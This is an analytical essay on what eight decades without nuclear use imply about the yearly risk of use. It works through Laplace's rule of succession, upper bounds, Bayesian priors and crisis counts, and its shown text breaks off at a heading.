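# What eighty years of nuclear non-use implies about the risk of use

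## What has and has not happened with nuclear weapons since 1945?

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or missile warhead that gets its explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945. Nine states now hold more than 12,000 nuclear weapons, but no state has detonated one against an enemy in the 81 years since those bombings. Some people see this as proof that nuclear threats keep the peace, others attribute it to a moral prohibition, and others to luck that could end next year. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly what has not happened, and a little probability theory.

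### Two bombings and two thousand tests

The first nuclear explosion was a test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. President Truman had already ordered the weapon's use against Japan on 1 June (Preble, 2025, *80 Years with the Bomb*). On 6 August an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It exploded between 550 and 580 metres above the city with the force of 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, according to Báo Mới's *Enola Gay*, and killed about 70,000 people at once. About 140,000 had died by the end of the year. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ناجية هيروشيما* puts the city's population before the attack at some 350,000, so the bomb killed roughly two in five. The second bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. *The Bombing of Nagasaki* (Lindsay, 2026) puts the toll there at some 40,000 instant deaths and another 34,000 in the following weeks.

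No one has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear History* (2026). That was still true in early December 2026, when Glavcom's *Ядерна зброя втрачає силу стримування* summarised an argument by Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, that Russia keeps invoking its nuclear arsenal in the war against Ukraine but has not used it.

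States have exploded many nuclear weapons in tests, however, so their non-use in war is not due to a shortage of working bombs. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by eight states, 528 of them in the atmosphere. In 1962 there were 178, or about one every two days. More than 2,000 tests took place before a treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, and fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). The most recent was North Korea's, on 3 September 2017. The tally depends on a few conventions. For example, it counts India's three simultaneous explosions of 11 May 1998 as one test, and it leaves out the "Vela incident" of 1979 because no government has officially confirmed it, though independent experts see strong evidence of an Israeli test with South African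 help.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use; the others were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. The total has fallen by more than four-fifths from its 1986 peak of about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). These outside estimates are uncertain because most of the nine nuclear-armed governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. The table shows the warhead figures of Kristensen and colleagues alongside the Arms Control Association's record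 of nuclear tests.

| State | First test | Number of tests | Warheads in military stockpile, 2026 | All warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,030 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 715 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 45 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 210 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 45 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 3 | 190 | 190 |
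| Pakistan | 1998 | 2 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | none confirmed | 90 | 90 |

A tenth state, South Africa, built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. It is the only country to have done so, as its foreign minister noted in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

### What counts as use

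Nuclear use means detonating a nuclear weapon against an enemy in war, and non-use means that no one has done so since 9 August 1945. This deliberately narrow definition excludes tests, even those meant to send a message, and accidents, such as a bomb burning in a crashed aircraft or detonating in its own bunker. A missile that a crew fires because of a false warning would count if it exploded on its target, since the crew means it for an enemy.

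Threats do not count as use either, and there have been many. In November 2026 Adevărul's *Rusia readuce amenințarea nucleară în prim-plan* reported that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, had raised the possibility of a preventive nuclear strike if Western states gave Ukraine nuclear arms. An alert goes further than a threat because the state readies its forces for launch. An American presidential advisory board later concluded, in a passage that Preble quotes, that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Neither side launched a weapon. Firing a missile that can carry nuclear warheads is not nuclear use if the warheads are conventional. Russia has fired one such missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*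 (2026) records that its warheads were conventional.

Other researchers define use differently. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts estimated the odds of escalation in invented crises set in 2029. The organisers counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as use, even a test in a remote place, because intentions are hard to read. A state might, for example, explode a small weapon high above international waters and call it a test, while the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics of nearby enemy warships without hurting anyone. The organisers chose a broad rule to avoid arguing over every such case, but granted that it is unsatisfactory to put a test above the Kara Sea in the same category as a strike on Kyiv.

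The Carnegie Endowment's wide rule is sensible for imaginary crises, but applying it to history would distort the record by counting all of Britain's tests in Western Australia as nuclear uses. The narrow definition fits the past cleanly, though it leaves hard cases open for the future. The choice of definition also matters when comparing forecasts. The participants generally thought that an adversary would most probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration shot, so a probability of "use" should be higher under the Carnegie Endowment's rule than under the narrow definition, perhaps much higher.

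### Any use, an exchange, a catastrophe

People who talk about "nuclear war" tend to conflate three events. The first is any use of a nuclear weapon, even a single small bomb on a battlefield. The second is an exchange, in which two nuclear-armed states detonate weapons against each other. The third is a catastrophic nuclear war, which kills a large share of humanity.

Nuclear weapons have been used in one war, and not in the 81 years since. There has never been a nuclear exchange, which was impossible until a second country had the bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949, so the record without an exchange is at least four years shorter than the record without any use. A catastrophic nuclear war also requires large arsenals, so it has been possible for even fewer years.

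It is hard to say how large the arsenals would have to be, because much of the killing might come through failed harvests. If enough soot from burning cities rises high enough, it can stay aloft for months or years, block sunlight and cool the planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. Hiroshima is the only documented nuclear firestorm, and the height of its smoke was uncertain for decades. Focus.ua's *Два слова в журнале изменили все* describes how a team led by David Romps at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that height. Ninety-seven minutes after the explosion, the bomber's navigator noted in his log that the cloud was gone. The aircraft was then about 750 kilometres away at an altitude of some 7,400 metres, so the team calculated that the plume must have reached at least 11.3 kilometres for the crew to have seen it for that long. Some scientists still doubt that nuclear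 firestorms can lift soot high enough to cause a nuclear winter.

A nuclear exchange and a catastrophic nuclear war both involve some use of nuclear weapons, so neither can be more probable than use. Any upper limit that the record puts on the probability of use therefore applies to them too. Estimating the probability of an exchange requires multiplying the probability of use by the probability that a use leads to an exchange. If use had a 1% chance each year and one use in ten led to an exchange, the yearly chance of an exchange would be 0.1%. Eighty-one years of non-use are evidence about the 1% but almost none about the one in ten, because there has been no use since 1945 whose aftermath anyone could observe.

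The bombings of 1945 provide little evidence about what would follow the use of nuclear weapons today. Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Its leaders did not know that such weapons existed, so the prospect of an atomic attack could not have pushed them to surrender beforehand. For that reason, the Carnegie Endowment study calls the case's relevance to the contemporary world "highly questionable". The study's participants disagreed about how far anyone could control escalation after a first use, and the historical record does not settle the disagreement.

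### From a record to a probability

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate can change from year to year. Africanews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said on 30 November 2026 that the risk of nuclear use was "reaching historic levels". Her claim was about the hazard rate at that moment, so a low average rate since 1945 would not refute it.

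A small yearly probability of use becomes a much larger one over decades. If the probability is p each year, the chance of no use in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one use in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. (Adding 2% thirty times gives 60%, which is too high because it counts futures with use in several years more than once.) Over 81 years, the same yearly probability gives about 80%.

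This formula assumes the same p every year. If p varies, the chance of avoiding use over the whole period is the product of the chances for each year, so very different histories can carry the same overall risk. One year with a 45% chance of use followed by 29 years with no risk is about as dangerous as thirty years at 2% each.

For any constant p above zero, the total probability approaches certainty over time. That lends some support to Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He said the idea that states can keep such weapons for ever without one going off, by design or by accident, "defies credibility", according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same conference that only total elimination could guarantee non-use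 (allAfrica, 2026), which in the formula means reducing p to zero.

Mabhongo's conclusion follows if the hazard rate never drops below some fixed floor, but it may not follow if the rate keeps falling. If the rate starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that nuclear weapons are ever used again is only about one in three. Even where the argument holds, it does not establish when they would be used. The chance of use passes one half after about 34 years at a constant 2% a year, but only after almost 7,000 years at 0.01%.

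All of this treats p as known, but nobody can observe p, so we have to infer which rates might have produced 81 years of non-use. For example, one hypothesis is that the yearly chance of use has been 1%, and another is that it has been 5%. The prior is the probability that a person gives each hypothesis before considering the record, say one half apiece. The likelihood is the probability of the observed record if a given hypothesis is true, which is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%, at 1% a year and 0.95⁸¹, or about 1.6%, at 5%. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the two results to sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after considering the record. The posterior is about 97% for the 1% hypothesis and about 3% for the 5% hypothesis.

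The conclusion depends on the prior. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher rate would still give it a probability of about 24% after 81 years without use. The 44% chance of 81 years without use is a likelihood, calculated by assuming a 1% annual rate, and not the probability that the rate is 1%.

The simplest kind of upper bound does not require a prior. It is the highest yearly rate of use at which eighty years of non-use would still have had at least some chosen probability, customarily 5%. A rate of 5% a year is too high, because it would give eighty years of non-use only a 1.6% chance, while a rate of 1% passes easily. The upper bound is not a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower.

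The record of non-use since 1945 is compatible with many levels of risk. If the chance of use were 0.1% a year, the chance of 81 years without use would be 92%. At 0.01% a year it would be 99%, so the record barely separates two rates that differ tenfold. Judgement does not easily narrow the range. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated in March 2022 a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

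## How strongly does non-use limit the yearly probability?

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has never happened despite many opportunities. It treats each opportunity as a trial. After n trials without the event, the chance of it on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1945 is a trial, 81 years of non-use give a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the coming year, though counting something other than years would change the figure.

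### An estimate from an unbroken run

The rule follows from a uniform prior, under which every yearly probability of use between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before looking at the record. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n quiet years (years without nuclear use) is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1). Under this prior, then, the chance of 81 quiet years is 1/82, and the chance of 82 is 1/83. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the 82nd year is quiet if the first 81 were. That chance is 82/83, so the chance of use in the 82nd year is 1/83.

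*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell 1989) describes a version of the rule that doesn't need a true p, which may seem an odd idea for a history that happens only once. An urn holds a fixed number of black and white balls, and every possible number of black balls is equally probable. If someone draws n balls without putting any back, and all are black, the chance that the next one is white is again 1/(n + 2), however many balls the urn held at the start. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found this result in 1799. If the balls are the years of the nuclear age, we can apply the rule without imagining repetitions of history. We still have to assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the years doesn't affect the probability, and that assumption fails if the hazard rate has changed.

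In a notorious example of his rule, Laplace took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. But he added at once, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, that these odds suit only a person who knows nothing about why the sun rises. Anyone who understands the mechanism should be far more confident. Background knowledge can also justify less confidence. The treatise notes that the rule gives a man of 80 a better chance of living another year (81/82) than a child of ten (11/12), because it takes no account of ageing. Likewise, the 1.2% estimate suits only someone who knows how long non-use has lasted and nothing else about nuclear weapons.

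Even such a person could defend a different number by choosing a different prior. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013) reports that Bayesian statisticians generally prefer the Jeffreys prior when they know nothing about a probability. It gives more weight than Laplace's prior to values near 0 and 1. Using either prior is like adding imaginary years to the real record. Laplace's adds one year with use and one without, so the estimate is 1/(81 + 2), or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior adds half a year of each, so the estimate is 0.5/(81 + 1), or about 0.6%, which is half as high on the same evidence. Neither prior describes well what a sensible person would have believed in August 1945, since each gives even odds of use in the first year.

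### An upper bound

The rule of three quickly approximates the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability p, a bound that needs no prior. If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, then p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 81 years the bound is about 3.7%, or 3.6% without the approximation.

*Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this use but warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. If 81 people took a new drug and none had a stroke, the drug might still cause strokes in one patient out of thirty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for thresholds other than the usual 5%. The bound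 on nuclear use rises to about 5.5% a year with a 1% threshold and falls to about 2.8% with a 10% threshold.

Laplace's 1.2% is an estimate of the yearly probability, and 3.7% is an upper bound on it. Anyone betting on the coming year, or weighing a policy's cost against the risk it removes, needs an estimate. Making one requires a prior, because it averages all the possible rates according to how believable each one is. The upper bound shows how high the rate could have been before 81 years without use would be surprising. Treating that bound as an estimate would triple Laplace's figure for no reason, and treating 1.2% as a ceiling would also be wrong, because a rate of 2% a year would still give a 19% chance of 81 years without use.

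Saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below a given figure requires a prior. With a uniform prior, that figure is 3.6%, which is close to the 3.7% bound and helps to explain why people read the bound as a probability statement about the true rate. With the Jeffreys prior, the figure is about 2.3%. The record alone sets no lower bound, since a rate of zero fits it perfectly.

### What the record can tell apart

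The estimate and the bound each reduce the evidence to one number. The table gives more detail by listing the likelihood of 81 years without nuclear use at each of five constant yearly rates. It also shows what each rate would imply for the next 30 years.

| Yearly probability of use | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
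| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 79% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 96% |

How strongly the record of non-use favors one yearly probability over another depends on how much more likely the record is under the first than under the second. The record was more than 2,000 times as probable at 1% a year as at 10%, so anyone who still believes in an average of 10% must already have had overwhelming reasons to. But it was only about twice as probable at 0.1% as at 1%, which is about as much evidence as one toss of heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than normal. Non-use would have to last about 330 years, until the 2270s, to be twenty times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%.

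The difference between a yearly probability of 1% and one of 0.1% is large over a lifetime. The cryptographer Martin Hellman points out that at 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not see a nuclear war in an 85-year life; the chance is 57%. At 0.1% a year it is about 8%. The record of non-use is least informative about rates in this range, where the practical disagreement lies, and most informative about very high rates, which few people believe in.

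The same difficulty arises in research on conventional war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates histories in which the rate of large wars never changes. Most of these histories contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one from 1940 to 2003. Six decades of calm therefore need not mean that large wars have become less likely.

### A full update, and two more

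Suppose that the yearly probability is 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 10%, and that each rate had a 25% chance of being right before considering the record. Multiplying each 25% by the likelihood of the record at that rate gives 0.2305, 0.1108, 0.0212 and 0.00005. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.3626, gives posteriors of 64%, 31%, 6% and 0.01%. The chance of use in the coming year is the average of the four rates weighted by these posteriors, or about 0.55%, down from 3.5% before considering the record.

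The 3% hypothesis now has a probability of only 6%, but it still accounts for almost a third of that 0.55%.

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist go through the same steps. The pessimist starts with 80% of the probability on the two highest rates, and the optimist with 70% on the lowest. Each cell shows the prior, then the posterior.

| Yearly probability of use | Equal priors | Pessimist | Optimist |
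|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% → 64% | 5% → 31% | 70% → 87% |
| 1% | 25% → 31% | 15% → 45% | 20% → 12% |
| 3% | 25% → 6% | 40% → 23% | 8% → 0.9% |
| 10% | 25% → 0.01% | 40% → 0.05% | 2% → under 0.001% |
| Chance of use in the coming year | 3.5% → 0.55% | 5.4% → 1.2% | 0.71% → 0.23% |

All three people now reject a yearly probability of 10%. But the pessimist's estimate, which started at about seven and a half times the optimist's, is still five times as high after 81 years of shared evidence. Most of their disagreement remains because it was about rates that the record does little to distinguish. To settle it, they would need other evidence, such as what happened in particular crises or how well deterrence works.

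### Can the risk be zero?

None of the four rates in that exercise was zero, so no length of non-use could have shown that nuclear weapons will never be used again. Laplace's rule has the same feature, because its uniform prior spreads probability over a continuous range and gives none to a rate of exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the long dissatisfaction with this result. Under the rule, after n trials without the event, the chance that the next z trials also pass without it is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), which shrinks towards zero as z grows. After 81 years without nuclear use, the chance of 82 more is one half, and the chance of a thousand more is under 8%.

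The English logician Augustus De Morgan complained in 1847 that such results are "at variance with all our notions". If someone has examined 100 cases and all agree, the rule still gives odds of about ten to one against the next 1,000 all agreeing. De Morgan answered that the rule gives only minimum probabilities for a general law, which other knowledge can raise. That works for the sunrise, but other knowledge could also lower the probability of continued nuclear non-use, as it lowers the man of 80's chance of survival.

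In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving a separate prior probability to the hypothesis that an event never happens. In the simplest form of his rule, "never" gets half of the prior and a uniform spread of rates gets the other half. A run of n trials without the event is certain if "never" is true and has a probability of 1/(n + 1) under the uniform spread. The run is therefore n + 1 times as likely under "never", which raises the probability of "never" from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 81 years without nuclear use, that probability is 82/83, or almost 99%. The probability of use in the coming year is the 1/83 chance that "never" is false multiplied by Laplace's rate, which is also 1/83. This gives 1 in 6,889, or about 0.015%.

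Jeffreys proposed a similar prior a year later for a finite population, with a third of the probability on "never", a third on "always" and a third on everything between. (This is different from the prior now called the Jeffreys prior, which gives "never" no probability.) Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider a variant with a quarter each on "never" and "always" and half on the rates between. Under that variant, after 81 years without use, the chance of use in the next year is about 0.03%.

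Haldane's figure is 83 times lower than Laplace's, from the same 81 years, so it matters whether his assumptions suit the case. They suit a problem like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which has held in every check up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and may well hold without exception. They suit nuclear weapons less well, because it is hard to defend starting with a 50% belief that no crisis, error or leader can bring about the weapons' use for as long as they exist.

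The near-certainty of "never" also depends on comparing it with a hypothesis that fits the record poorly. The uniform half of the prior puts nine-tenths of its weight on yearly rates above 10%, which 81 years without use all but rule out. If the alternative were instead a rate of 0.1% a year, which gives a 92% chance of 81 years without use, the probability of "never" would rise only from 50% to 52%. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for alternatives with rates closer to zero. If those rates average 1%, the record favours "never" by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 82 in Haldane's version.

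Zabell's urn suggests a milder way to avoid a zero probability of "never", which arises only if the future is endless. If the nuclear age lasts N years in all and the first n have passed without use, the chance that the rest will too is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For example, if states abolish their nuclear weapons 200 years into the nuclear age, Laplace's rule today gives a 41% chance that they will not use them again before then.

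### Published estimates

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), began with one war involving nuclear use in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year. She gave reasons to distrust this figure, chiefly that the United States faced no nuclear-armed opponent in 1945. Excluding that war hardly changes the result, however. Laplace's rule applied to 74 years without nuclear use gives 1/76, or 1.3%, because the uniform prior adds one imaginary year of use in place of the real one. The agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't confirm either one.

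Rodriguez combined her historical figure with surveys and forecasts and arrived at about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Her sources disagreed widely. In 2018, forecasters with strong track records gave the equivalent of 0.4% a year for a deadly nuclear attack by a state, while the median answer in a 2005 survey, which asked experts about a nuclear attack within a decade, was equivalent to about 2.2% a year. The chance of eighty-one years without an attack is 72% at the lower rate and 16% at the higher one. The record therefore favours the forecasters' rate by a little over four to one, which is useful evidence but would not change a confident expert's estimate very much.

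*Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017), a paper for the US Air War College, finds the record consistent with one nuclear war a century. Steward counts three nuclear crises in about 60 years: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. That is one every 20 years, or a 5% chance of a crisis each year. He then assumes that a crisis has a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear war, which makes the yearly probability of nuclear war 1%.

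Steward's estimate depends mostly on his assumed 20% chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war, which is an illustration with no data behind it. At 20% per crisis, three crises in a row had a 51% chance of ending peacefully, so the assumption fits the record. But a 1% chance per crisis fits better still, and three crises are too few to rule out any chance below about 63%. At Steward's rate of crises, the yearly chance of war could then be anywhere from zero to about 3%. His model also assumes that every nuclear war grows out of a crisis, so it leaves out war caused by a false alarm in a calm year. He reasonably concludes only that the evidence cannot meaningfully distinguish one war in 100 years from one in 10,000. The likelihoods support this, since 81 years without nuclear war would have a 44% chance at the first rate and a 99% chance at the second.

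Lundgren reaches a higher estimate by splitting the risk into parts. He estimates a 44% chance that international crises or nuclear mishaps would have caused a nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. Adding the risk that a large conventional war would turn nuclear raises the total to 61%, or 2.1% a year. He arrives at these figures after taking into account that no nuclear war happened.

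Lundgren puts the risk from the Cuban crisis at 21%, the average of President Kennedy's reported estimate of between one in three and one in two and his adviser McGeorge Bundy's estimate of 1%. He then lowers this to 7.5% to account for the peaceful ending and for other crises, which he counts together as equal to one more Cuba. For mishaps, he estimates how often people mistake one for an enemy attack by updating on a single known case, a Soviet false alarm in September 1983. That case is open to interpretation, since the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. Excluding it lowers his estimate of the risk from mishaps over the whole Cold War from 35% to 15%.

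Lundgren tests his assumptions by halving or doubling seven of them. The 44% falls to 7% with all seven at their optimistic values and rises to 91% with all seven at their pessimistic values. Over 44 years, those figures correspond to about 0.2% and 5.4% a year. The higher rate is above the rule-of-three bound for the whole period since 1945, though the Cold War rate could have been higher than the average. The lower rate is close to rates that are indistinguishable from zero on this record. Lundgren argues that the mean of his model is still the best estimate until someone finds better evidence. That is reasonable for someone who shares his priors, but the 81 years of non-use give others little reason to adopt them.

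## What should count as one trial?

Laplace's estimate of 1.2% for the coming year counts each of the 81 years of non-use as one trial, but nothing about nuclear weapons makes the year the natural unit. A trial could just as well be a decade, a day, a war or a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. When the record is short, the choice of unit can change the estimate a good deal.

### Two seismologists and one quiet decade

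In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region where seismologists have watched for ten years without seeing an earthquake. The local architects want to know the chance of another quiet decade. Ada, the chief seismologist, counts the decade as one trial, so Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3, or 67%, chance of quiet. Her assistant Byron counts it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%.

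Ada and Byron have the same evidence and use the same rule, but they started from different priors. Ada's uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake in a decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, while Byron's uniform prior on the chance in a year gives ten quiet years in a row a probability of only 1/11. Byron therefore began by expecting an earthquake within the decade, and ten quiet years have only partly changed his mind.

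Sevilla and Erdil remove the choice of unit by making the trials ever shorter, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Suppose T years have passed without the event and are divided into N equal trials. The next t years contain Nt/T trials of the same length, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1) that the event happens in none of them. As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the expression approaches 1/(1 + t/T). This is the time-invariant rule, and it gives the same answer in years, days or seconds. For the seismologists, T and t are both ten years, so the chance of another quiet decade is one half. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's argument about how long things last leads to the same formula.

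### The imaginary event

The time-invariant rule still depends on a prior. If an event occurs at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it doesn't occur in t years is e^(−λt). Someone who knows nothing about λ should hold the same beliefs whether the rate is measured per year or per day. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets that condition. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so a rate between 0.01% and 0.1% a year is as plausible as one between 1% and 10%.

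There are infinitely many tenfold ranges, so equal weights cannot sum to one. This is not a problem if the event has happened at least once. After S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). But if there have been no events, the formula gives a 100% chance that none will happen, because the prior puts infinite weight on rates near zero and a record without events does not reduce it. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd. They add one "virtual success", an imaginary occurrence of the event, which sets S to 1 and gives 1/(1 + t/T) again.

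They also derive the formula from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which favours patterns that short computer programs can produce. But that derivation assumes the event will eventually happen, so it does not independently support the virtual success.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that adding a virtual success amounts to assuming that low rates are unlikely. The rule is therefore unreliable when there is good reason to expect a long wait, unless the record is long enough to outweigh the prior. They also advise against using it to forecast a period much longer than the record.

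Even after 81 years of non-use, the estimated risk can still depend heavily on the prior. Sevilla and Erdil describe Tom Davidson's alternative, which keeps one virtual success but sets the first year's probability from background knowledge. If someone in 1945 had put the first year's risk of renewed use at 2%, Davidson's method would now give about 7% for the next ten years. If they had put it at 0.1%, the method would give about 0.9%. The time-invariant rule gives 11%.

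### When to start the clock

The choice of time unit hardly changes the estimate for the next ten years. Eight complete decades without use give a 10% chance (1/10) of use in another decade. Yearly trials give 10.9% (10/92), and the time-invariant rule gives 11.0% (10/91). The seismologists disagreed so much because their record was only as long as the period they were forecasting. Similarly, in 1955, after ten years of non-use, switching from decades to continuous time would have raised the estimate for the following decade from 33% to 50%.

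The start date can matter much more. Counting from 1949, when a second state acquired the bomb, gives 77 years without use and an 11.5% chance of use in the next ten. Counting from 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up, gives 35 years and a 22% chance.

Starting the record in 1991 gives the Cold War years a weight of zero, which is right only if they are no guide to the present at all. The usual reason for starting then is that the Cold War was different, and most people would add that it was more dangerous. If it was, its 46 years without nuclear use are better evidence about calmer times than 46 calm years would be. If a Cold War year was twice as dangerous as a present one, it should count double, which makes the record worth 127 present years and lowers the chance of use in the next ten to 7%. If a Cold War year was half as dangerous, the record is worth 58 present years and the chance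 is 15%.

A record that starts in August 1945 begins with two nuclear attacks, and counting them as events would raise the estimated risk. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out an event if the period was chosen to begin with it. Their example is a list of great plagues that begins in the second century with the Antonine Plague. Any such list has to begin with a plague, so the first entry shows only that plagues of that size are possible. By the same reasoning, the 1945 bombings should not be counted, because they were used to choose where the record starts.

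Unlike with plagues, we know when the use of nuclear weapons became possible, so we can count from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, a start date that does not depend on any use. Treating Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single event, and adding the virtual one, gives a 21% chance of use in the next ten years, or almost 30% if the two bombings count separately.

But these figures assume a steady rate, which fits 1945 very badly. At a steady rate, a single event in 81 years would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in the first three weeks. The first bombs were ready in the middle of a war with a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. It makes more sense to treat 1945 as proof that nuclear use is possible and to start counting afterwards.

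### Counting crises

Few people think a quiet week in 1996 tested non-use as severely as a week of the Cuban missile crisis. One way to allow for this is to count confrontations instead of years. The standard catalogue, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025), covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. The count for the same history is 1,131 if each state in a crisis is a separate case, or 1,000 if each pair of opponents is.

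Most of these crises could not have led to nuclear use, because they took place before 1945 or between states without nuclear weapons. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) analysed 300 crises from 1963 to 2019, including many regional quarrels between minor powers. Counting every crisis as a trial would make non-use look far better tested than it has been.

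In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used a narrower set, crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, to study whether the side with the larger arsenal wins. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-examined his data in *Survivability not Superiority*. The data cover 1946 to 2001 and contain 20 crises, from the Korean War to the standoff between India and Pakistan after the December 2001 attack on India's parliament.

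None of the 20 crises led to nuclear use, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/22, or 4.5%, for the next one. The 95% upper bound is about 14% per crisis. There were 20 crises in 56 years, or 0.36 a year, and multiplying that rate by 4.5% gives a yearly chance of 1.6%.

That is higher than the 1.2% from counting years only because the list stops in 2001, which leaves out 25 years of non-use. Treating each of the same 56 years as a trial gives 1/58, or 1.7%. More recent work adds at least three crises. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional threats between nuclear powers, includes the war in Ukraine, over which Russia and the United States have tried to coerce each other, and a 2013 confrontation between the United States and North Korea. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) discusses a 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. With 23 crises in 81 years and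 a 4% chance of use in the next one, the yearly risk is 1.1%.

Adding or removing a few crises barely changes this result. With k crises in T years, the yearly figure is k/T multiplied by 1/(k + 2), which is close to 1/T unless k is very small. Higgins and colleagues would drop the Six-Day War, because the CIA did not believe that Israel had a usable nuclear weapon at the time, and a crisis in the Congo in which the United States only helped a Belgian rescue mission. Without those two, the yearly figure is still 1.1%. The shortest list, in Graves's *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, has only two major crises, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Laplace's rule then gives a 25% chance of use in the next one, but such crises are so rare that the yearly figure is 0.6%, about half the figure from the longer lists.

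A list of crises also leaves out some ways nuclear use could begin. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 scenarios, which differ partly in whether a conventional war or a crisis comes before the attack. Bennett, in an agenda for case studies of nuclear risk, identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered doing so, and thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Adding the close calls to the other cases to get 25 trials would mix two different events, since an accident at a bomber base does not count as nuclear use.

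### From time to exposure

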